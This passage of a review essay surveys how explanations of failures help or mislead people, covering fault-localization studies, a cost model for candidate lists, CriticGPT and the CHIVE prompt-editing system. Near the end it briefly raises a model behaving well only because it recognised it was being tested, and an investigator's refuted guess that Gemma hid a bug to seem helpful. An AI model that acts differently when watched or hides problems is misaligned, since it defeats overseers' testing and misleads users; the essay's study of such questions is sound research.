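A line scores 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does, and 0.5 if every test runs it. The programmer then sees the lines listed from most to least suspicious, with no reason given for any of them.

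Researchers usually judge these tools by how far down the list the faulty line appears, assuming that programmers start at the top and stop when they reach that line. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested this assumption with 34 graduate students. The students had 30 minutes to find out why square blocks in a Tetris game rose when the player rotated them, and another 30 to find out why NanoXML, a program that reads structured text files, rejected a valid document.

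In the main experiment, 24 students used Tarantula's list for one task and ordinary debugging tools for the other. Average times were slightly shorter with the list on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who completed both tasks, those with the list finished the Tetris task in about 9 minutes, compared with 14.5 minutes for those without it, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than one of all the students would be, because Parnin and Orso chose the group by its results.

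The other ten students had the list for both tasks, but half of them saw it with the faulty lines moved. In Tetris, the faulty line dropped from 7th place to 35th. In NanoXML, it rose from 83rd to 16th. Neither change made a significant difference, and the students who saw the improved NanoXML list were slower on average. With five people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Still, the students' behaviour suggests why position might matter less than researchers assume. Four of the five who had the worse Tetris list found the fault by working from the line in third place, which was in the same function as the faulty line.

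Few students went through the list in order. More than a third of their moves skipped at least one line, and those jumps passed over ten positions on average. The students also changed direction about ten times each. Many said they scanned the list for a line that fitted what they already suspected. Only the students who finished neither task tended to go through the lines in order.

Reaching the faulty line often didn't help. Ten students in the main experiment clicked on it, but only one stopped using the list at that point. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Seeing the line was not enough for them to work out what was wrong, much as the fault locations had not been enough for Alaboudi and LaToza's developers.

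The number of false candidates seems to have mattered on the harder task. Several students said they gave up on the NanoXML list because too many of its lines were irrelevant. A rank of 83 in a program of 4,408 lines puts the fault in the top 2%, but 82 lines still come before it. On the Tetris task, students could skip much of the list by looking for words such as "rotation" and "square". People who already have an idea of the cause can evidently cope with more false candidates than people who don't.

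The list had one benefit that completion times don't measure. Quite a few students without it stopped the Tetris blocks from rising by rewriting the rotation code, which hid the symptom but left the fault in place. No student who used the list to fix the fault did this.

Programmers say they want short lists. Kochhar, Xia and colleagues surveyed 386 practitioners in more than 30 countries for *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization* (2016). About 91% of the respondents said that a tool succeeds only if it ranks the faulty code fifth or higher, according to *On Usefulness of the Deep-Learning-Based Bug Localization Models to Practitioners* (Polisetty, Miranskyy and Bener, 2019). To satisfy three quarters of the respondents, a tool would have to succeed three quarters of the time. These are stated preferences, and the respondents might look further down a list when a bug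 is urgent.

Newer tools use language models to explain why each candidate is on the list, which many of Parnin and Orso's students had asked for. *Better Debugging* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents CrashTracker, which lists the blocks of code that may have caused an Android app to crash. The average list has 6.35 candidates. If one is the culprit, more than five are false, so precision is low. But most of the false candidates come after the culprit. The tool's mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the culprit's position, is 0.91. That is possible only if the culprit comes first in at least 82% of crashes, so a developer who starts at the top will seldom reach the false candidates.

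Yan and colleagues then had a language model write the explanations, using facts extracted by conventional program analysis. Users' satisfaction scores were 67% higher than for explanations from the analysis alone. These scores don't measure whether users found or fixed the fault, and a well-written reason might also make a false candidate more convincing.

Language models can also pick out faulty lines. Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, tested four models on 558 Java bugs and scored complete answers separately from partial ones. The models often found some of the faulty lines but not all of them. They also sometimes named different lines when the researchers repeated the same request, even with the randomness setting at zero. No developers took part, so the study doesn't show what people would do with such lists.

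### When another candidate is worth listing

Adding a candidate to a list makes it less likely that the true cause is missing, but it also gives the reader more to check. A short calculation shows when adding one is worthwhile. Suppose that a failure has one true cause and that the reader checks the candidates in order, stopping when they find it. Each check takes effort *c*. If the reader reaches the end of the list without finding the cause, they face further effort *M*, perhaps because they have to investigate from scratch.

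Let *p* be the probability that the next candidate is the true cause, judged before anyone has checked anything, and let *q* be the probability that none of the candidates above it is. The reader gets as far as the new candidate only if all the earlier ones were wrong, so listing it adds an average of *q* × *c* to the cost of checking. It saves *M* if it is the true cause, which is worth an average of *p* × *M*. The candidate is worth listing if the saving exceeds the cost:

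*p* × *M* > *q* × *c*, or equivalently *p*/*q* > *c*/*M*

The left side of the second version, *p*/*q*, is the chance that the candidate is right once the reader has ruled out all the candidates above it.

In an invented example, five candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. A check takes 30 minutes and a missed cause has a penalty of 100, so a candidate needs a *p*/*q* above 0.3.

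| Candidate | *p* | *q* | *p*/*q* | Average cost if the list ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 80 minutes |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 75 minutes |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 74 minutes |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75 minutes |
| Fifth | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 77.5 minutes |

Three candidates qualify, and a list of three has the lowest average cost. The third starts with only a 10% chance of being right, but that rises to 33% for a reader who has ruled out the first two. At most one of the three can be true, so the best list for this reader has a precision of 1/3 or less.

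The average F1 score is higher for a single candidate than for the list of three, even though the single candidate takes the reader six minutes longer. A single candidate has an F1 of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The list of three contains the true cause 80% of the time, and its F1 is then 0.5, for an average of 0.4.

In this example, listing too many candidates does less harm than listing too few. Adding a fourth candidate raises the average time lost by one minute, and listing all five raises it by three and a half, whereas stopping at one raises it by six. These results depend on how long a check takes and how much time a miss loses. Every candidate would be worth listing if a check took 10 minutes, but only the first would be if it took 45. Fujiu and colleagues' preference for recall makes sense for a technician who can inspect a gripper quickly while a production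 line stands idle. Chraim and colleagues describe on-call engineers who act on one or two suspects. For these engineers, checks may be slow compared with the time they would lose by missing the cause.

The rule can end the list too soon because it considers one candidate at a time. Suppose the most likely cause has a probability of 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each. With the same times as before, the second candidate has a *p*/*q* of only 0.2 and fails the test. Yet the reader loses an average of 75 minutes with a list of all six, compared with 80 with the first alone, because the full list is certain to include the cause. When many unlikely candidates together cover most of the remaining possibilities, it is safer to compare the total time lost with whole lists.

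Checks also differ in how long they take. The search is shortest on average when people start with the candidates that have the highest ratio of probability to checking time. A two-minute check on a cause with a 5% chance should come before a 30-minute check on one with a 50% chance, since 0.05/2 is larger than 0.5/30. Tools that rank candidates by probability alone don't account for checking time.

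The rule's weakest assumption is that readers recognise the true cause when they check it. Most of the students in Parnin and Orso's study who clicked on the faulty line kept searching. If readers in the example recognised the true cause only half the time, even the first and most likely candidate would have just a 25% chance of ending the search, below the 30% needed to justify the time it takes to check. Instructions for testing a hypothesis, like those Alaboudi and LaToza supplied, may make the true cause easier to recognise, and might help readers more than a better ranking would.

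### When the reader cannot check

The calculation no longer applies if the reader can't test the candidates. Someone who reads five causes, one of them true, and picks one at random will be right one time in five. If the explanation had named only the true cause, they would have been right every time. Extra candidates that take a programmer a few minutes each to check can therefore lead this reader to choose the wrong cause.

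The best length for the list changes too. With the probabilities from the example, a reader who picks at random from the first three candidates will be right 27% of the time, since the list contains the cause 80% of the time and the reader then has one chance in three. Picking from all five gives 17%, and taking only the first gives 50%. Longer lists are more likely to contain the true cause, but that doesn't help a reader who cannot identify it.

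Few people choose entirely at random. A reader who knows that the list runs from most to least probable can pick the first item and be right half the time, however many others follow. But the order has to be reliable, and in Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, a developer who always accepted the first hypothesis would have been wrong every time. People may also be able to dismiss some candidates immediately, although Das and Chernova's participants did worse with full lists than with selected facts even when they had pictures of the scene.

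Another option is to act on every item. The robot's owner could clear the whole desk, and the robot could then pick up the credit card. That works if each repair takes little time or money and does no damage. It is a poor approach when the repairs are slow or expensive, and even when it succeeds, the owner hasn't learned which object was the problem and is no better at predicting the next failure.

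Whether readers can check a list of possible causes depends partly on their time and skill. A list of suspect lines of code can help a programmer, but it is useless to someone who cannot read code and may be no more useful to a programmer who has only two minutes. Readers who can't check the list may in practice treat it as an explanation rather than a set of hypotheses.

### AI critics that find more bugs and invent more

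OpenAI faced the choice between missed and false causes when it trained language models to review code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that commented on code from ChatGPT. Each comment quoted part of the code and described what was wrong with it. OpenAI wanted to help the contractors whose ratings it used to train ChatGPT, because they were missing many of ChatGPT's mistakes.

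In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged this as insecure because files in a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2", would also pass.

To train CriticGPT, contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, partly on whether the critiques mentioned the planted bug. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the ratings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would score highly.

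CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than contractors did on their own, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems much more often than people did.

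The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to mention any particular bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between precision and recall. Their measure of precision is loose because it combines invented bugs with nitpicks, which may be true but not worth mentioning. A contractor might waste half an hour looking for an invented bug and dismiss a nitpick in seconds, so a single rate for both is a poor measure of how much time the surplus comments waste.

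The researchers could move along the trade-off without retraining the critic, by using a search method. The program makes the critic begin a comment by quoting some part of the code, and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic add another comment to each, and repeats the process for four rounds. This produces 28 critiques of various lengths. The program then picks the one with the highest total:

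total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

In a made-up example, a critique with two comments scores 2.0 and one with five comments scores 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the program picks the short critique. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, so it picks the long one. The bonus sets how much quality can be lost for each extra comment, much as the ratio of *c* to *M* sets how unlikely a candidate can be and still belong on a list. The researchers tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments.

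They also tested people working with the critic. Contractors received a review form already containing the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting reviews covered serious problems about as fully as the critic's and much more fully than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the critic's reviews, but more than the contractors' unaided ones. No length setting let the critic alone match the teams' coverage with as few spurious claims.

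So the contractors filtered out some of the false claims but let others through, even though they could run the code and look things up. This is more realistic than the checking that the listing rule assumes. But these reviewers were paid and had most of an hour for each piece of code, and someone in a hurry would presumably let more through.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the first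 included only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. The 24% may also include cases in which a false criticism persuaded the contractor.

The researchers did not know which balance of missed and invented bugs was best. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings at each point on the trade-off and train a model on each set, which they considered too expensive. In terms of the listing rule, they could change how many comments the critic made, but they had no estimate of how much a missed or invented bug would harm the finished model. The error rates are now mostly of historical interest because they come from GPT-4-era models that reviewed short pieces of code.

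Some newer evaluations of AI reviewers leave false alarms out of their main measure of fault-finding. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared five AI systems with human reviewers on 600 machine-learning research papers. For each paper, they pooled the flaws that human and AI reviewers had reported, had a language model remove the invalid and invented ones, and measured what share of the rest each reviewer had found. Human reviewers found 31% of the critical flaws, while two of the AI systems, DeepReview and CycleReviewer, found 35% and 22%. This measures recall, so invented flaws do not lower a system's score, even though a paper's author has to answer each one.

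## How false and unneeded causes affect beliefs, effort and trust

A programmer can test a false lead and discard it, but many readers can only decide whether to believe an explanation. Most experiments on such readers have replaced a right explanation with a wrong one or played down part of an explanation, rather than lengthening a list of causes. Their results therefore apply to particular kinds of extraneous cause, mainly false claims and details the reader's task doesn't require. Most of the experiments also used explanations of why an AI system gave an answer, right or wrong, rather than why a machine failed.

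### False reasons for correct answers

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested what people learn from a correct answer that comes with a false reason. They asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person read a description of each style, classified six photographs without help, and was then assigned to one of four groups of 40 to classify 12 more. One group had no help, one saw an AI system's answers, and two saw the answers with explanations of up to three sentences each. The AI's answers were always correct. Finally, everyone classified six new buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

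GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the explanations. The incorrect ones mentioned features that participants could see in the photograph but gave reasons that belonged to a different style, so looking at the building would not expose the error. However, the false reasons replaced the true ones rather than adding to them, so these explanations had low recall as well as low precision.

| Group | Correct before | Correct with the AI | Correct afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
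|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones. The AI's advice was always right, so every mistake meant that someone had gone against it. This happened in 14% of cases with incorrect explanations and 7.5% of cases with correct ones.

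After the AI was removed, the gap between these two groups was 9.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The groups were already 6.7 points apart before anyone saw an explanation. People given incorrect explanations also improved by 11 points over the whole study, almost as much as the other two groups that had AI help.

Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the false reasons damaged people's ability to do the task. They call this a misinformation effect, a term from research on how misleading information distorts memory. They point out that accuracy fell more when people with incorrect explanations lost the AI than it did over the same stages in the group that never had it. But losing the AI's answers is enough to explain the drop, because accuracy fell by almost the same amount for people who had seen only answers (22.5 points) as for people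 with incorrect explanations (22.7 points).

There is better evidence that the false reasons affected people's beliefs about the styles. A language model scored participants' descriptions against the correct features of each style, and its scores agreed well with two human raters' scores. People who had read incorrect explanations classified new buildings about as well as people who had seen only answers, but their descriptions scored significantly lower (p = 0.046). Their scores were not significantly lower than those of people who had read correct explanations. A robot's owner might likewise learn which repair works without understanding why, and then choose badly when a different failure occurs.

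The researchers note that real explanations are often partly right, and they suggest testing different mixtures of correct and incorrect explanations. An experiment that put true and false reasons in the same explanation would be more like the sentence that names both the newspaper and the lamp.

### Expertise and confident wording

In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues included explanations that could be partly right. Their AI system named the species of a bird in a photograph and described the features that supposedly identified it. They counted a description as incorrect if any part of it did not fit the species named, so a description with the right size but the wrong head colour would be incorrect.

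The 69 participants took a test that divided them into 41 experts and 28 non-experts, and then each identified 12 birds. For each bird, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and explanation, and chose again. The AI identified half the birds correctly. Half of its explanations were correct, both when its answer was right and when it was wrong.

With the AI's help, non-experts identified 48.8% of the birds correctly when the explanation was correct and 42.9% when it was not. This difference of 10 judgements out of 168 is weak evidence of harm. Experts were more accurate than the AI, which scored 50%, with either kind of explanation, and were better than non-experts at rejecting wrong advice. Morrison and colleagues did not report separate results for partly wrong descriptions, so the experiment cannot show how much harm one false detail does among several true ones.

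They also varied how confident the explanations sounded. Some used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", others used "might be" and "appears to be", and the rest used neither. The wording had no significant effect on whether people followed good advice or rejected bad advice. This doesn't support the idea that a robot could safely name extra causes if it sounded unsure. But the hedges applied to the whole explanation, not to the specific details that were doubtful. A robot that said "The newspaper was in the way, and the lamp may have been too" would tell its owner which cause was uncertain.

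Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report in *Imperfections of XAI* that incorrect explanations affected people's reliance on the AI and their accuracy when working with it. The full study had 136 participants, some of whom saw photographs of similar birds instead of a written description.

### Selecting causes that make sense to the reader

An explanation can also include accurate details that the reader does not need. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether playing down such details would help people judge film reviews as positive or negative. Participants had help from a model that the researchers had trained on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. Its explanation coloured the ten words that had most influenced its prediction, blue for positive and red for negative. These could include words such as "this" and "to", which reveal nothing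 about the reviewer's opinion.

The researchers first asked people which words in ten sample reviews they considered relevant. Some people chose the words themselves, while others agreed or disagreed with the model's choices. A simpler model learned from these answers to predict which words people would consider relevant in new reviews. The software then greyed out the remaining words in each explanation but left them readable.

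In the first experiment, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews, with explanations fitted to each participant. The model was wrong about half of the reviews. The selective explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance (following the model when it is wrong). One problem was that people who chose their own words supplied only 11 different ones on average, compared with 52 for people who responded to the model's choices. With so few words to learn from, the software sometimes greyed out useful ones such as "best".

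The second experiment, with 161 people, used the majority view of earlier participants who had responded to the model's choices. When the researchers drew the reviews at random, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced over-reliance from 44.4% to 31.5%. Selective explanations did not help two other groups, who judged the original 20 reviews, so the benefit depended on which reviews people saw.

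The selection seems to have helped by removing emphasis from words that had led the model to a wrong answer. In random reviews that the model got wrong, the share of highlighted words supporting the right answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. People did not finish faster, so greying out words did not noticeably reduce the effort involved.

For someone judging a review, the word "this" is an unneeded detail. But if it contributed to the model classifying a favourable review as negative, it is a true cause of the failure, and an engineer repairing the model needs to know about it. Leaving "this" out of the explanation could therefore help a filmgoer but mislead an engineer. Lai and colleagues recognise that selecting information can conflict with describing the model faithfully. For debugging, they suggest keeping the original explanation intact and adding highlights to it.

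In both experiments, people given selective explanations felt they understood the model better, but the researchers did not test whether they could predict what it would do. These people may have understood it less well, because the explanations emphasised the words that made sense to people and played down some of the odd ones the model had used.

### Reading little and inferring too much

An extra cause can mislead people only if they read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that people often spend very little time on explanations. They analysed data from 283 people who each predicted whether 15 university students would finish their studies or drop out. For each student, participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice.

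Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation. Of the participants who received it and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. They had little reason to read on, because the case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice.

Final choices made in under two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably took longer over harder cases, so this difference does not mean that reading the explanation did harm.

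Reading time also depended on the format. The explanations all showed how important each feature was, using highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or written text. People took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Someone whose robot has just failed already knows that something is wrong, and may read more carefully than most of these participants did.

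Spillner and colleagues did not vary how many features an explanation covered, so their study cannot show whether people skim longer lists more. If they do, the order of the causes would matter. A reader who stops after the first item would learn about the newspaper if it came first, however many irrelevant objects followed, but would miss it if the lamp came first.

Careful readers can still draw conclusions that an explanation does not support, as people did in the credit-card interviews for *Explanation Navigator*. The paper calls an explanation "leaky" when readers need to know hidden details about how it works to interpret it correctly. In one example, someone correctly identifies the features that most affected a prediction but wrongly infers that increasing a feature that counted against an applicant would help.

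A longer list could worsen this problem by giving readers more items to misinterpret, or reduce it by leaving fewer questions unanswered. The study tested neither possibility. Its researchers used only six of the 23 available features in their model, to limit how much participants had to consider, and did not vary that number.

### Satisfaction and accuracy

People often like explanations that give them a lot of information. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 698 people to imagine receiving an AI decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Each person considered one scenario and ranked six explanations of the decision. One explanation listed all the causes. The other five made comparisons, for example with a successful applicant or with the person's own past circumstances, and most gave only a few causes.

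Across the scenarios, people ranked the full list highest for trust, usefulness, understanding and overall preference, but lower than most of the other explanations for how easy it was to tell important information from unimportant. For the refused loan, the full list mentioned the applicant's lack of income, but also her good credit score, her sex and that she was single. People liked the full list less in this scenario than in the others, and favoured explanations that concentrated on employment and income.

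Participants ranked all six explanations together, which may have made the short ones seem incomplete. Someone who receives only one explanation would have nothing to compare it with. The study also did not ask participants to detect mistakes, so it does not show whether the explanations they trusted most would have helped them do so.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, measured both satisfaction and accuracy. They asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and to explain their answers in writing or by highlighting words. Another 136 people then judged whether answers were right, with human explanations, machine explanations or none. They believed all the answers and explanations came from an AI.

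Each participant saw four correct answers and four wrong ones, each with an explanation that supported it. One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" instead of "Khagan", and the highlighted words, including "posthumously declared", came from the same sentence as its answer. An explanation like this can look relevant even when it supports a wrong answer.

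Participants judged 95% of the correct answers accurately but only 52% of the wrong ones. Those who trusted the AI more tended to judge fewer answers accurately, with a correlation of −0.38. The correlations were weaker for satisfaction (−0.25) and for how helpful people found the explanations (−0.26).

People found human highlights more helpful than highlights from either of the two machine methods. Yet they were most accurate with integrated gradients, the machine method with the lowest ratings. People who saw its highlights judged 81% of answers correctly, compared with 72% for human highlights and 79% for no highlights. These differences were not statistically significant, so they do not show that a bad explanation helps. But people spent longer on each answer with integrated gradients than with human highlights. Pafla and colleagues suspect that the unconvincing highlights made them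 check the passage more thoroughly.

This experiment provides little evidence about the length of explanations because the researchers limited machine highlights to 15 words, close to the human average. People did trust explanations written by ChatGPT less than sentences taken or paraphrased from the passage. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's wordiness may have been the reason, but they did not test this.

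The negative correlation with trust also depends on how often the machine was wrong. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right half the time in this experiment, but every time in the architecture experiment, where the AI made no mistakes. Trust does not improve accuracy by itself, but it does less harm when the machine is usually right.

### The case for trust

Designers might still want people to trust explanations, because people may not read explanations they distrust. An owner who has learned to ignore a robot's messages will miss the one that correctly names the newspaper as the cause. Designers therefore have a reason to avoid false causes, which could make people doubt the true ones. In the music recommender study, trust was lowest when explanations were unsound.

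There is little evidence, however, that distrust stops people from reading explanations. In Pafla and colleagues' study, participants took longer over the explanations they found least helpful, but the task required them to judge every answer, whereas a robot's owner can stop reading. The architecture experiment took about 15 minutes on average, which is probably too short for people to develop a habit of ignoring explanations.

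Trust is also a poor sign that an explanation is true. In that experiment, average trust in the AI was nearly as high with incorrect explanations (47.1%) as with correct ones (48.8%), and it was 44.7% with answers alone. A designer who judged explanations by trust alone could mistake adding plausible but irrelevant causes for an improvement, especially since Ahn and colleagues' participants trusted the fullest explanation most. To find out whether the owner benefits, the designer would also have to check whether the owner can still find the newspaper.

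## Explaining the mistakes of language models

A robot's owner can check an explanation by looking at the desk, but a language model's mistake is much harder to inspect. The model's answer depends on every word of the prompt and on billions of learned numbers, and it may change from one run to the next. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can compare an explanation with them directly.

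Without a list of true causes, nobody can calculate an explanation's precision or recall. Researchers can still run counterfactual tests by editing the prompt and seeing whether the mistake becomes rarer. Each test shows whether one candidate cause made a difference, which gives some idea of precision. Recall is harder to estimate, because researchers can't test a cause that nobody has thought of.

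### Counterfactual simulatability

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict how the model will answer related questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has given the reader a wrong mental model.

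A sensible explanation can fail this test. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. But when the researchers asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no.

To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions. People then inferred the model's answer to each one from the explanation, or marked the question as one that the explanation did not settle. The first measure covers only the settled questions:

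simulation precision = settled questions on which the inferred answer matches the model's / all settled questions

If an explanation settles six questions and readers correctly infer the answers to five, its simulation precision is 5/6, or 0.83. The second measure is about how varied those questions are:

simulation generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of settled questions

If three settled questions have pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3 and the generality is 0.7. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it settles a wider range of questions.

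Simulation precision is the share of predictions that are correct, whereas the precision of a list is the share of its causes that are true. An extraneous cause lowers simulation precision only if one of the questions tests it. Someone who reads that a newspaper and a lamp stopped the robot may wrongly expect that moving the lamp would help, but this mistake won't lower the score if every question is about newspapers. Simulation generality can't replace recall either, because an explanation can let people answer varied questions and still omit a true cause.

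Chen and colleagues measured the simulation precision of explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is how often people who read an explanation correctly predict the model's answers to related questions. For yes-or-no questions, it averaged about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Simulation precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was, and more general explanations were not more precise. The study did not vary how many causes an explanation named, so it does not show whether naming more causes lowers precision.

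A reader may also predict correctly without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) accounts for this by collecting predictions both before and after the reader sees the explanation. If accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, the explanation has added only five percentage points.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find surprising behaviour and test its possible causes. It first runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator, usually another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.

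The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects new responses, and a third model uses the yes-or-no question to count how many still show the behaviour. The question stays the same across experiments, so the rates are comparable. Finally, a language-model judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from zero to one less than "max" and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

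The investigator also tried other edits:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs added | 43% |

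Renaming either parameter removed most of the errors, so the mistake depended largely on the two names appearing together, much as the newspaper stopped the robot only when the paperweight was on top of it. The error persisted without the rest of the script, so the rest was extraneous. In the terms used for the self-driving cars, the pair of names is roughly a sufficient explanation, and each name alone is roughly a necessary one.

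CHIVE's final report lists the supported causes and then the refuted ones, each with its experiments. A reader who suspected the surrounding script can see that someone tested it and found no effect. The report names extraneous candidates without presenting them as causes, so they should mislead readers less than irrelevant facts after the word "because". Karvonen and colleagues did not test the format on people.

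The word "refuted" can still mislead. The investigator suspected that Gemma avoided mentioning the bug in order to seem helpful, but rejected this idea because Gemma still made the mistake in 43% of responses when the prompt asked it to look for bugs. That request had halved the error rate, however. Even if the suspected motive is wrong, someone who wants fewer errors would benefit from knowing that the request helps.

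### How large an effect counts as a cause

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had moved it by at most 15, and they left out anything in between. The claim about renaming both parameters is therefore true, and the claim about adding a comment is false. The request to look for bugs moved the rate by 44 points, so they left out the claim about it.

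The gap is wide so that it is unlikely to be due to chance. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two rates, each measured from 30 responses, has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A difference of 15 points can therefore easily arise by chance, but one of 50 is very unlikely to.

The drawback is that weak causes count as false. If five features of a prompt each raised the error rate by 10 points, each would be labeled false, although together they might account for most of the errors. The labels are therefore good for testing whether someone can tell strong causes from weak or irrelevant ones, but the causes labeled true are not a complete list of what made a difference.

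Karvonen and colleagues did not treat the investigator's written explanations as the correct answers, because many are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause. They also found that having a language model grade such explanations directly was unreliable. Models without special training often wrote longer explanations with more guesses, which could inflate recall-like scores.

Possible explanations for a model's behaviour are easy to produce. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used a tool to find the cause of a model's odd behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older models, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, both models named the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Working out which guess is right is harder. CHIVE's experiments cost about a dollar per behaviour in fees for the investigator,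 so for anyone who can run the model, it makes sense to test even fairly unlikely candidates.

### Tools that read a model's internal activity

Researchers sometimes cannot run the experiment needed to explain a model's behaviour. For example, they may want to know whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. They hope to answer such questions with tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's claims to test whether three of these tools help identify causes.

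An AI agent read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. Other versions could also call one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answers questions about a language model's activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features, which are recurring patterns that often have a short label such as a topic.

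None of the tools improved the predictions. Each agent's score was how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. GPT-5.5 also did no better with tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of them, and its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

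The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. The researchers looked at this most closely for the natural-language autoencoder. Among 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, its descriptions stated the causal link for three, or 0.6%. Vaguer hints of a link appeared for 47% of these claims, but also for 30% of the claims whose edit had made little or no difference. These hints added almost nothing to what the agent could work out from the conversation.

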